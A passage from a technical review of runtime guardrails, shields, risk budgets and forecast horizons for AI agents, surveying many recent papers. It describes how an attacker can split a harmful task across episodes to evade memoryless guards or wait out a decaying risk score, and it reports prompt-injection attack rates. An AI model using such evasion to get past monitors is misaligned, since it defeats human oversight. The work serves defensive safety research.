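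Small risks also add up under the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its guarantee holds for a whole run at once, but its cap on the probability of harm applies to each step separately. With a cap of 0.1 per cent, the probability of at least one harm over 500 independent steps can still reach 39 per cent.

The risk estimates being summed must also be accurate for the steps the agent actually takes. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a parent agent creates helper agents. Half of the helpers' proposals are harmless and half carry a risk of 2r, so a monitor that reports r for every proposal is right on average. If the parent tends to send the risky half for approval, the approved actions carry a risk of 2r and the sum is half what it should be. Wang's theorem therefore requires each estimate to hold given everything known before approval,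 including whatever led the agent to select that proposal. If those estimates never total more than δ, the chance of any harm is at most δ, however the actions depend on one another. Wang warns that a learned monitor's score does not by itself meet the requirement on each estimate.

### Steps that are harmless on their own

A guard that evaluates each call separately can give sensible estimates and still miss the harm. For example, a marketing agent might send a draft campaign to an outside platform. The call is routine, but it leaks confidential information if an earlier step copied internal prices into the draft.

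*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 cases of this type, each paired with a harmless twin that ends in the same call. A checker that saw only the final call and the company's policy flagged 9 per cent of the violations. A second checker also read the earlier steps and records such as approvals and sensitivity labels, and worked out the current state before judging the call. It flagged 96 per cent of the violations and passed 94 per cent of the harmless twins, with a median delay of 0.43 seconds per call.

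The 9 per cent is low partly because Cong and colleagues kept only cases in which no individual action reveals the violation. It measures how much a guard without memory misses in such cases, but not how often they arise. Access to the history alone isn't enough, since a rule-based guard that read the earlier steps without reconstructing the state left 92 per cent of these violations in place.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) compresses an agent's history into a cumulative risk state with sixty possible values. Two of the state's three components keep the highest level reached so far, so a run of harmless steps can't erase an earlier risky one. The third records whether the agent's actions can be undone.

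A guard with a record of earlier calls would still allow the three hundred small deletions. Deleting all the logs raised the one-week log-odds of harm by 2.5, which is less than 0.01 per call if spread evenly over three hundred calls. Even with a perfect record of the first 199 deletions, the guard would pass the 200th, because the rule compares making that deletion with withholding it, and the first 199 files are missing in both cases.

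### A limit for each release and a limit for the whole deployment

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set two limits. The threshold α applies to a single release, which for an agent would be one action. A second limit, A_safe, applies to everything the guarded system does:

log-odds of H if the guarded system runs − log-odds of H if it always abstains ≤ A_safe

The three hundred deletions count in full here, because a system that always abstains deletes nothing.

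Keeping every release below α does not guarantee that the deployment stays below A_safe, because many releases that are acceptable one by one could combine into a larger effect, as noted in a remark after the paper's main theorem. Even with a perfectly honest predictor, the designers must therefore check or assume that the deployment stays below A_safe for their own harm event and way of deploying the system. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a predictor whose guarded deployment exceeds A_safe, and this bound would be of little use if deployment with the ideal predictor exceeded A_safe too.

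If increases in log-odds simply added, the limits could be far apart. A release that raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1, far below the factor of 2.7 that triggers a block at α = 1. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000, the first such release raises it to about 1.1 in 10,000. A hundred of them raise the log-odds by 10 and the risk to about 69 per cent. Ten releases just under α would raise the risk to almost the same level.

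Whether the increases add up to the total risk depends on the continuation each forecast assumes. If the sequence of actions is fixed and each forecast assumes that the agent stops after the action being judged, the baseline for each action is the risk left by the previous one, so the changes add up exactly to the total. The rule counts decreases as zero, so its sum can be higher than the total but not lower. The paper's definition instead keeps the deployment rule in place for all other queries. Both sides of each comparison then already include risk from later releases, so the differences no longer add up to the total.

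Bengio and colleagues do not resolve this gap, but write that a concrete system must establish how the changes at single releases relate to the change over the whole trajectory. If the deployment has a bounded horizon, its designers could then divide A_safe among the releases, using either a fixed threshold for each or a budget that the guardrail updates over time. Bengio and colleagues leave resets between episodes and schedules that vary α to future work.

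### Why forecasts of the same outcome do not add

One-step risks can be added because each covers a different moment. Forecasts that run to the end of the episode all cover the same event, so adding them counts the same risk repeatedly. If a predictor puts the chance of harm by Friday at 0.1 per cent after each of 500 steps, the risk is still 0.1 per cent, even though the forecasts add up to 50 per cent.

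Let M_t be the forecast, after step t, that H will happen by a fixed end date. Suppose the forecast is calibrated, meaning that it equals the true chance of harm given everything known at that step. New evidence can then move it up or down, but not in a direction anyone could predict. If tomorrow's forecast will average 2 per cent, today's should already be 2 per cent. In symbols:

E[M_(t+1) | everything known at step t] = M_t

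Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The property limits how often a low forecast can become a high one. Of the episodes that start with a forecast of 0.1 per cent, for example, at most 1 per cent ever reach a forecast of 10 per cent. Because the forecast is calibrated, at least a tenth of the episodes that reach 10 per cent end in harm. If more than 1 per cent reached it, more than 0.1 per cent of the whole group would end in harm, which contradicts the starting forecast.

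This is a case of Ville's inequality, which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses to limit false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes it as extending Markov's inequality from a single random quantity to the whole path of a process. The bound does not depend on the number of steps, so a guard that blocks at 10 per cent would interrupt at most one such episode in a hundred, even if it updated its forecast at every token.

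The inequality limits alarms but does not limit missed harm. A forecast can jump straight from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. If it jumps when the agent proposes a call, the guardrail can still block that call, but if it jumps on later news, there may be nothing left to block. In the server example, the forecast stays at 6 per cent, below a threshold of 10 per cent, until two days after the deletion, when the auditor decides to come.

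The forecast climbs steadily from 1 in 10,000 to 69 per cent when each forecast assumes that the agent is about to stop and the agent then carries on. Under the martingale property, a calibrated forecast of what the agent will really do can't routinely rise by 0.1 in log-odds at every one of a hundred steps. Given that the agent would take all hundred steps, the first forecast would have been 69 per cent. A designer can use forecasts that assume stopping and keep a running total, or use forecasts of what the agent will really do and skip the total. The second option requires the predictor to forecast the agent's whole course from the start.

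The forecast's end date must also stay fixed. A forecast for "the next 24 hours" covers a new day each morning, so a steady risk of 0.1 per cent a day adds up in the same way as a one-step risk.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a related method published by Sadhuka and colleagues in 2025 that accumulates evidence instead of risk. At each step, it divides the probability of a checker's scores so far among unsuccessful trajectories by their probability among successful ones. Because the ratio uses all the scores so far, many mildly suspicious steps can together raise an alarm that none would raise alone. On a successful trajectory the ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so an alarm set to go off at 100 does so at most 1 per cent of the time, however long the trajectory runs. This guarantee is exact only if both probabilities are known exactly. The paper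 also describes a threshold estimated from sample trajectories, which catches more failures but can exceed the intended rate of false alarms if the sample is unlucky.

### A one-step check with a long-term guarantee

The controller of a robot or self-driving car has the same problem and very little time to compute. Checking only the next instant is fast, but small chances of leaving the safe region accumulate. Simulating the whole future at every instant takes too long. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) keeps the fast check but applies it to the probability of staying safe over the long term.

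Let F be the probability that the system stays in its safe region for a chosen period, given its present state. The designers want F to be at least 1 − ε. At every instant, the control action must satisfy

expected rate of change of F ≥ −a × (F − (1 − ε))

where a is a positive constant. While F is well above the target, an action may lower it, but only at a limited speed. At the target, no action may lower it any further on average. Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and every action meets the condition, the expected value of F never falls below 1 − ε. The controller looks only an instant ahead because F already contains the long-term forecast, which the designers can compute in advance if it assumes the ordinary controller.

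The condition was tested on a simulated point that moves randomly along a line and becomes unsafe below a certain value. The target was a 90 per cent chance of staying safe over 10 time units, and the controller always took the riskiest action that the condition allowed. The expected safety probability stayed close to 90 per cent. Three existing methods, which constrain only the next moment or the next sampled step, failed to keep it high.

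The guarantee is an average over runs, so F can fall below the target in a particular run. The guarantee also depends on the time window chosen. If the window moves forward as time passes, the guarantee covers each window separately, and two successive windows with a 10 per cent risk each can have a combined risk of up to 20 per cent. Designers can instead fix the end of the window, so that it shrinks as time passes.

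The guarantee holds only if the designers know the equations of motion and the size of the random disturbances, the controller observes the exact state, and F varies smoothly with that state. In the simulation, each estimate of F also took 10,000 sampled trajectories. Nobody has equations of motion for a language-model agent on a company server, and deleting a file is not a smooth change. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to such an agent, but the form of the check might. A guardrail could estimate how much a call lowers the chance of finishing the episode safely, instead of whether the call itself is dangerous.

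Such a guardrail would still have to make assumptions about later actions. An extended version, *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024), defines one probability of staying safe if the current controller continues and another if the best available controller takes over. A state can look dangerous by the first measure and safe by the second, because a better controller could still avoid the harm.

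### Fixed shares and running budgets

The simplest way to respect a limit on an episode's total risk is to give each step a fixed share of it. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. It trains a second, cautious policy as a backup and lets the agent act only if the risk of taking the action and then following the backup is below that step's share. Otherwise the backup acts. If the episode has T steps and may carry a total risk ε, each share can be ε/T. If the episode has no fixed length, the shares can shrink so that their sum never exceeds ε. For example, if the limit is 1 per cent and the first step gets half of it, halving the share at each later step leaves about 0.001 per cent for the tenth.

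Giving each step a fixed share of the allowed risk wastes much of the allowance. If 1 per cent is split evenly over 500 steps, each step is allowed 0.002 per cent, so the guardrail would block an action with a risk of 0.5 per cent even if the other 499 were harmless. The shares are also too small to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that allowed steps cause harm less than 0.002 per cent of the time, a tester would need about 150,000 independent steps with no harmful ones.

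A running budget lets the agent use its allowance where it needs it. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield in which the budget is a probability that the agent carries from state to state. Before acting, the agent assigns a new budget to every state that might follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by how likely each state is, may not exceed the current budget. Suppose the budget is 1 per cent and the next call will reveal whether a backup of the logs exists, with equal chances of each result. The agent could then continue with 1.8 per cent if there is a backup and 0.2 per cent if there isn't.

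The agent also may not give a state a budget below the lowest risk achievable from that state, so an unsafe state must have a budget of 100 per cent. Since the average budget can never rise, an agent that starts with 1 per cent can reach an unsafe state in at most 1 per cent of episodes, by the same reasoning as for the calibrated forecast. The proof requires known probabilities for everything that affects safety. *ProSh* (2025) tracks a similar budget without a known model, but it limits an expected cost, and its two conditions hold only approximately.

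Wang's 2026 proposal for language-model agents gives each episode a total risk allowance δ. A governor deducts the estimated risk of each irreversible action from it just before approving the action. Helper agents in a sandbox, where outside controls make the harm impossible, use none of the allowance until one of them requests the power to act. Wang proves that deducting risk at this point permits everything that deducting it when a helper is created would permit, and sometimes more.

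Wang also calculates the total risk when agents pass authority on to helpers without such an account. If each authorised agent has a 0.1 per cent risk of failure and authorises 0.9 others on average, the whole tree of agents has a risk of about 1 per cent. If the average is above one, some chains of authority never end, and the total risk stays above a fixed level however safe each agent is. These results come from a simplified model that assumes independent failures and no limit on the size of the tree.

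In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built and tested a risk budget for tool-using agents. Fixed rules and a language model give each step a risk score. Before a step runs, the system samples several possible outcomes and averages the scores of the worst ones, giving most weight to the very worst. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and asks for another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe reply.

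On the AgentDojo test, this cut the success rate of attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 47.5 to 3.9 per cent, and the completion rate for legitimate tasks rose from 56.7 to 63.3 per cent. On another test, in which attackers put their instructions directly into the prompt, the average attack success rate across four models fell less, from 77 to 45 per cent.

In the second test, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the budget, 81 per cent when Pan and colleagues removed it, and 70 per cent with no defence at all. The defence's protection evidently comes from the budget. But removing the budget seems to remove both the running total and the power to block, so the comparison doesn't show that a shared budget works better than a separate limit on each step. The amounts counted against the budget aren't probabilities, so staying within a budget of 20 implies no particular chance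 of harm.

Any cumulative budget can also run out before the agent has reversed a temporary change, such as moving the logs to another disk. The agent would need to reserve enough of the budget to undo the change before making it.

### Budgets that reset

Most guards carry no information over from one episode to the next. Wu and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful task into fragments and spreading them over several episodes, so that no single episode contains anything unsafe. They prove that if everything a guard observes within the episodes is statistically the same with and without the attack, then the guard, however capable, flags attacks exactly as often as it flags harmless work.

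Carrying a risk score from one episode to the next doesn't fix this if the score fades with time. Suppose a suspicious episode sets the score to 0.9, the guard blocks above 0.5, and the score loses a fifth of its value each episode. After three quiet episodes, the score is 0.46 and the attacker can try again. The wait is the same after every attempt, so a longer deployment gives the attacker more attempts.

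Their own system, LoopHarness, stops the fading permanently once the agent's work breaks a definite rule, such as a check on who authorised a task. It carries over evidence of attack but not an action's importance or a checker's uncertainty, because otherwise ordinary work would slowly make the guard stricter. In tests, attacks on the records that persist between episodes succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time against LoopHarness, compared with 88 to 98 per cent against the other defences. The agent completed 97 per cent of its tasks when there was no attack. The attacks targeted what the other defences do not track, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

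This approach works well against an attacker who leaves evidence, but less well for honest work in which every call carries a small risk and breaks no rule. A risk budget that never resets would eventually stop an agent doing such work. At 0.002 per cent per call, a 1 per cent budget lasts for 500 calls. If the budget instead resets with every episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one harm across a hundred episodes can reach about 63 per cent.

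## How far ahead a forecast must reach

Every risk estimate that a guardrail compares with a threshold or deducts from a budget covers some period of the future. A longer forecast captures more of the possible harm, but it requires more computation and depends on more assumptions. How far ahead it must reach depends mainly on how long someone could still prevent the harm.

### The point of no return

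A car travelling at 30 metres per second, roughly motorway speed, covers 30 metres in the one second its driver takes to react to an obstacle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes 5 seconds and another 75 metres, so the car stops after 6 seconds and 105 metres. If the driver knows that the next 105 metres will stay clear, she can keep going without forecasting the road beyond, because she can still stop for whatever is there.

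The point of no return is the last moment at which an intervention could still prevent the harm. If a guardrail will check again in time, its present forecast only has to reach the next check, plus the time it takes to notice the danger and act on it, even if the harm would come later. A driver who looked at the road only once a second would need to forecast an extra second of travel at full speed, for a total of 7 seconds and 135 metres. Even this short forecast has to include other people's behaviour, since a lorry might pull out of a side road 60 metres ahead.

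On the server, the point of no return depends on what the delete command does. If it erases the logs at once, they can't be recovered after a later check, so Monday's forecast must cover the whole time anyone might need them. If it moves them to a recycling folder that the server empties after a week, Monday's forecast only has to show that the logs will still be recoverable at the next check. The long forecast is then needed only when the server is about to empty the folder.

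But a guardrail that runs only when an agent proposes a call would not make that later check, because the server empties the folder on its own schedule. The designers would have to add a check when the deletion is due or treat the scheduled deletion as part of Monday's action.

### Harm within k steps

Let R_k(s) be the probability of reaching a harmful state within k steps, starting from state s. Computer scientists call this bounded reachability and compute it backwards, starting from a horizon of zero:

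R_0(s) = 1 if s is harmful, and 0 otherwise

R_k(s) = 1 if s is harmful; otherwise, the average of R_(k−1)(s′) over the possible next states s′

The average weights each next state by its probability. An action's risk is the same average, taken over the states that could follow that action. Each pass through the list of states adds one step to the horizon, so a 20-step forecast takes 20 passes. Following every possible course of events separately would be infeasible, because ten possible outcomes at each step make 10^20 courses over 20 steps.

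For example, an agent proposes to move a company's order database to a new disk (the numbers are invented). With probability 0.1, the move stops halfway and leaves part of the database on each disk. Nobody has lost an order yet, but the next action matters a great deal. One step ahead, the risk of the move is therefore zero. Two steps ahead, it is 0.1 times the risk from the half-moved state:

| Assumed next action | Chance of lost orders from the half-moved state | Risk of the move, two steps ahead | Verdict with a 1% limit |
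|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's habit: try to repair the database | 0.5 | 5% | Block |
| A safe fallback: restore a copy made before the move | 0.02 | 0.2% | Allow |
| The worst choice: wipe the old disk to free up space | 0.9 | 9% | Block |

A guardrail that looked only one step ahead would allow the move in all three cases.

### What to assume about the next action

The 5 per cent estimate is right if the agent behaves as it has in the past and nothing intervenes. The 9 per cent estimate is an upper limit whatever the agent does, which is useful if an attacker might have taken control of it. The 0.2 per cent estimate is right only if some part of the system will restore the copy. A guardrail that can only block calls can stop a bad repair attempt, but it can't restore the copy, so the database stays half-moved.

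A guardrail that applied the 1 per cent limit to every action would even block the rescue, because restoring the copy carries a 2 per cent risk. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for a set number of steps with high enough probability. When no action meets that standard, it allows only those nearly as safe as the safest one available.

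### Probabilistic shields

A shield is a guard for a reinforcement-learning agent that uses an explicit model of the agent's surroundings, with a list of states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest alternative instead of a fixed limit. Their shield allows an action if

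δ × risk of the action ≤ lowest risk among the available actions

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk. In the half-moved state, restoring the copy has the lowest risk, 2 per cent, so the shield would allow it and block the repair attempt. The agent always has at least one permitted action. But if one option carries no risk at all, the shield blocks every option that carries any, unless δ is zero.

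This formula calculates the risk of each action as if the agent will make the safest possible choices afterwards. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices could still cause harm with high probability. They considered assuming the worst later choices instead and applying a fixed limit, but such a shield can leave the agent with no permitted action.

They also limited the forecast to a fixed number of steps. Over an unlimited horizon, the probability of eventually breaking a safety rule is often 1, whatever the agent does now, so the forecast can't separate good actions from bad ones. And because they had learned their model from observation, its errors accumulated with every extra step.

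The main test was the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The table gives the share of games the agent won during training.

| Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Jansen and colleagues report that, with three or four ghosts, a ten-step shield could not protect the player from encirclement long enough to finish the game. An encircled player cannot escape, and the moves that lead to encirclement can look safe over the next ten steps. The shield still raised the average score with four ghosts from −129 to 340, because it often saved the player for a while. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because the mazes also differed in size and the team relaxed the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress.

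In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields that have no information about an agent's later choices. They prove that no such shield can both keep every agent within a risk limit and leave alone every agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Their proof uses a small example in which the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states. In each state, it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm over the whole episode is 50 per cent.

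An agent that chooses the harmful action in only one of the two states stays within the limit, while an agent that chooses it in both causes harm every time. When an agent proposes the harmful action in the left-hand state, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the right-hand state. Allowing the action in both states lets some agents exceed the limit, but blocking it in either state interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

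A shield must therefore assume something about the paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most dangerous. In their experiments, the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, while the pessimistic shield was as restrictive as one that permits only the safest actions.

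Their most useful construction calculates risk from what the shield will permit. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, and considers further permissions one at a time from logs of the agent's behaviour. For each one, it calculates the risk of the most dangerous agent the enlarged shield would let through, and adds the permission only if that risk is within the limit. This also determines which estimate to use for the database. If the system requires the copy to be restored whenever the move fails, the worst permitted continuation carries a risk of 0.2 per cent, and the guardrail can allow the move. If it also permits the repair attempt, the risk is 5 per cent.

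The method needs known probabilities and can require very large logs. The shield must also block a new choice until at least the next episode, because adding permissions during an episode would break the guarantee.

### Filters that keep a backup plan

A short forecast can give indefinite protection if there is a reliable fallback. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive safety filter that does this for physical machines. Before each action, the filter searches for a plan of N steps that begins with the proposed action, or with one as close to it as possible. The plan must keep the machine within the safety limits throughout and end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, such a plan could be to brake to a standstill.

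If the filter finds a plan, the machine takes only its first step, and the filter searches again from the new position. If the filter finds none, the machine follows the rest of the last safe plan and then hands over to the known controller. The machine starts with a complete safe plan and never takes a step without one, so it stays safe for as long as it runs, even though the filter never plans more than N steps ahead. The backup plan has to be safe but doesn't have to do the task well, which usually makes it easier to find.

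*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) includes a similar check among the options for a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Before every action, a verifier must certify that a backup controller would very probably still be able to return the system to safety afterwards. If certification fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. It can do so because the verifier certified at the previous step that the backup controller could recover from the present state.

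In the server case, a filter of this kind would need to predict only whether the server can restore the logs, which requires knowledge of the server alone. That is easier than predicting whether an auditor will want the logs, which requires knowledge of the company, its regulators and its legal disputes. The filter could allow the deletion once the agent had made and tested a copy, provided that a later check protected the copy.

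### When the fallback is missing or the model is wrong

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends a message that contains customers' passwords, nothing it does next will return the situation to a safe state. A filter that required a backup plan would block every message that can't be unsent, including harmless ones. To allow any of these messages, the guardrail has to estimate the harm each could cause, however late that harm might come.

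Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose controller is not safe to switch off while the car is moving. Such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

A wrong model is harder to handle, because the backup plan may work only in the forecast. In the simplest version of their filter, Wabersich and Zeilinger assume that the model is perfect within a trusted region and require every plan to stay inside it. Their full version allows for uncertainty by surrounding each plan with a margin that widens at each step. The whole margin must fit within the safety limits, so a longer plan leaves less room to manoeuvre.

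Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small departures from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that steers the machine back to where the original filter works. This calculation always has a solution because it treats the safety limits as soft. It helps only if the machine can survive outside the limits for a while. If the server's nightly backup has been failing unnoticed for a month, the guardrail will detect this only after the agent has deleted the logs, unless somebody tests the backup first.

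### A long horizon in a one-step check

A guardrail can look far ahead without repeating a long calculation before every call. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues gave a one-step formula that averages the harm of the possible next states. The formula also works over a long horizon if the harm of each state s is measured by a value function, V(s), which is the probability that harm eventually follows from s, given some assumption about later actions. In the database example, V of the half-moved state is 0.02 if the system will restore the copy, and the formula gives 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent. Jansen and colleagues computed the risk of each action over ten steps in advance and stored the results in a table.

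When there are too many states for a table, developers can train a neural network to estimate V. After each recorded step, training moves the estimate for the old state towards 1 if harm has occurred, and otherwise towards the estimate for the new state. Over many episodes, high estimates spread back from the harm to the states that tend to precede it. The network may then assign a high risk to a half-moved database even if no orders have been lost yet.

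A learned V describes the agent and fallback that produced its training data. If the developers replace either, the estimates can be wrong even though the server works as before. The network also learns little about harms that are rare in the data or that appear after the recording stops.

For some systems, a verifier can check a learned function instead of repeating the long forecast. The function must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every harmful state, and must have an expected value at the next step no higher than its current value. If these conditions hold everywhere, the function's value in any state is an upper bound on the probability of reaching harm from there, however long the system runs. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026 version) describes learned certificates of this general type as promising because they are much easier to check than to find. The check still requires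 a model of how the system moves from state to state, which is far easier to write for a power grid than for an agent with access to a company's email.

### How discounting hides late harm

Reinforcement learning usually gives less weight to later events. The developer chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and an event t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. Jansen and colleagues trained a Pac-Man agent with γ = 0.8, so being caught ten steps later counted for 11 per cent as much as being caught at once. Their shield did not discount later events. Wabersich and Zeilinger likewise discount the task objective but require safety at every time step.

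If a developer trains the harm predictor with discounting, the predictor's output is no longer the probability of harm. With γ = 0.99, a harm that is certain to happen in 500 steps receives a score of 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so a veto threshold of 1 per cent would allow the action. An agent trained to keep this score low could do so by delaying the harm instead of preventing it.

A discounted score can be interpreted as the probability of harm before the episode ends, if the episode has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step for unrelated reasons. With γ = 0.99, episodes would last about 100 steps on average. The score is correct if episodes do end at random in this way and harm after the end doesn't count. The harm from losing logs does count after the end, because the auditor needs the logs whether or not the agent is still running.

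Discounting also helps when states form a loop. Without it, a learner that copies estimates from one state to the next can get stuck, because any value is consistent if every state in the loop shares it. A fixed horizon avoids this problem and keeps the output a true probability, but it leaves out harm that occurs even one step after the deadline.

### Why caution costs more over a long horizon

Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail in 2024 whose verdict depends on the highest harm estimate among the theories that remain plausible. For a fixed set of theories, that estimate cannot fall as the horizon grows, because any harm within 10 steps is also a harm within 100. Differences between theories can also grow from negligible at one step to very large over a longer horizon.

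The table shows two invented theories about what follows a call. The mild theory has a weight of 95 per cent and assigns each later step a 0.01 per cent risk of harm. The severe theory has the remaining 5 per cent and assigns each later step a 0.1 per cent risk.

| Horizon | Mild theory | Severe theory (the cautious estimate) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
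| 10 steps | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 steps | 1.0% | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 steps | 9.5% | 63% | 12% |

With a limit of 5 per cent, a guardrail that used the cautious estimate would block the call at a horizon of 100 steps, while one that used the average would allow it. At 1,000 steps both would block it, even if the mild theory is true and the designers would accept a risk of 0.01 per cent per step. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* would face the same difficulty, because it can work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact values, and a range that is narrow for one step becomes wide over many steps.

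More data would help only slowly. A thousand steps without harm would lower the weight of the severe theory from 5 to about 2 per cent, so a cautious guardrail would still count it as plausible. And if two theories make the same predictions for the first 200 days after a deletion but different ones for day 300, no record that ends on day 200 can distinguish them.

Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions, however much data the system has. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Comparing the harm each theory predicts from acting and from abstaining would also help, because any harm predicted in both cases would cancel out. The theories could still disagree about what the action itself causes. The loss of usefulness from these wrong predictions would be in addition to any loss of accuracy at long range.

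### Guarantees with an end date

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by guaranteeing safety only for a limited time. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier. Their systems could run indefinitely, or for a fixed period before shutting down or entering a safe mode unless they pass verification again. A shorter period leaves less for the verifier to check.

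A shorter horizon also leaves less time for the world model to go wrong. If the model has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety over 1,000 steps guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety in reality.

Dalrymple's 2024 version of ARIA's programme sets no general time limit. A typical certificate would state that if one condition holds at time t0, the probability of another condition at time t1 lies within a given range. The designers choose the end date, t1, for each such certificate. Dalrymple's example of a safety specification has no end date and requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

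ARIA's programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical modelling and verification. A limit on harm relative to doing nothing is still one example of what these tools should be able to express, again without a time period.

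An agent's actions can still have effects after its time limit ends. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, even when the deployment is short. For example, an agent that runs for an hour on Monday can delete logs that someone needs on Thursday, so the verifier has to consider that later harm. If the specification counts only harm that occurs by Friday, the guarantee doesn't cover any harm from the missing logs when an auditor comes the following Monday.

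## How well guardrails predict delayed harm

No equations of motion describe how a language-model agent behaves, so guardrails for these agents forecast harm using recorded runs or language models. Developers report high scores for these guardrails, but very few of the tests include harm that occurs long after the action.

### Counting what happened in earlier runs

In *ProbGuard* (2025), first published as Pro2Guard, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues reduce each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. They record 30 runs of a task and count how often each combination of facts follows each of the others. From these frequencies they calculate the chance that the run never reaches an unsafe combination. This is the bounded reachability calculation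 without the time limit. The guardrail intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold, θ.

In simulated household tasks, an agent without the guardrail behaved unsafely in 41 per cent of runs and completed the task in 59 per cent. With θ = 0.9 and a rule that stopped the agent at the first alarm, unsafe runs fell to 2.6 per cent, but completion fell to 10 per cent. When the guardrail explained the danger and let the agent reconsider, the agent behaved unsafely in 14 per cent of runs and completed the task in 48 per cent.

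Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. With θ = 0.3, the guardrail warns only when its estimate of the chance of a violation exceeds 70 per cent. At this setting, it warned of every traffic violation and collision 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms on safe drives. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning grew to 38.66 seconds, but the guardrail flagged every safe drive as well. The longer warning is not evidence of foresight, because a guardrail that warned constantly would give even longer ones. Blocking at a 1 per cent risk would also have stopped every safe drive in the test.

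*SafetyDrift* applies similar arithmetic to office agents. It groups the sixty values of its cumulative risk state into five levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimates how agents move between them from 357 recorded runs of 40 tasks. In this model every agent eventually reaches a violation if it runs long enough, so the monitor predicts violations only within a limited horizon. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level has an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5 per cent from any level. On test runs the monitor caught 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of safe runs.

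The type of task alone, without any information about how a particular run was going, could account for nearly all of the monitor's scores. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before the first step would have caught 180 of the 186 violations, or 97 per cent, with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs, or 12 per cent.

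The labels are also crude. *SafetyDrift* counts a violation when an agent that has read sensitive data takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email. Its labelling doesn't account for whether the agent removed the sensitive details first. Some of the 100 communication runs may therefore have ended in a harmless email, and predicting that the agent would send it still counts as correctly predicting a violation.

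### Prompting a language model for the consequences

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action by an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In the main example, an agent gets a project to run by upgrading the copy of Python that the operating system depends on. The project works at once, but the package manager and other services break later. Another example is an agent that clears logs that a future audit will need.

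Before each action, SafePred gives a language model a text version of the current screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. The model first predicts how the screen will change. Then, without simulating the steps in between, it writes a short account of the later effects, covering whether the action moves the task forward, creates an obstacle the agent may be unable to undo, or leads away from the user's goal.

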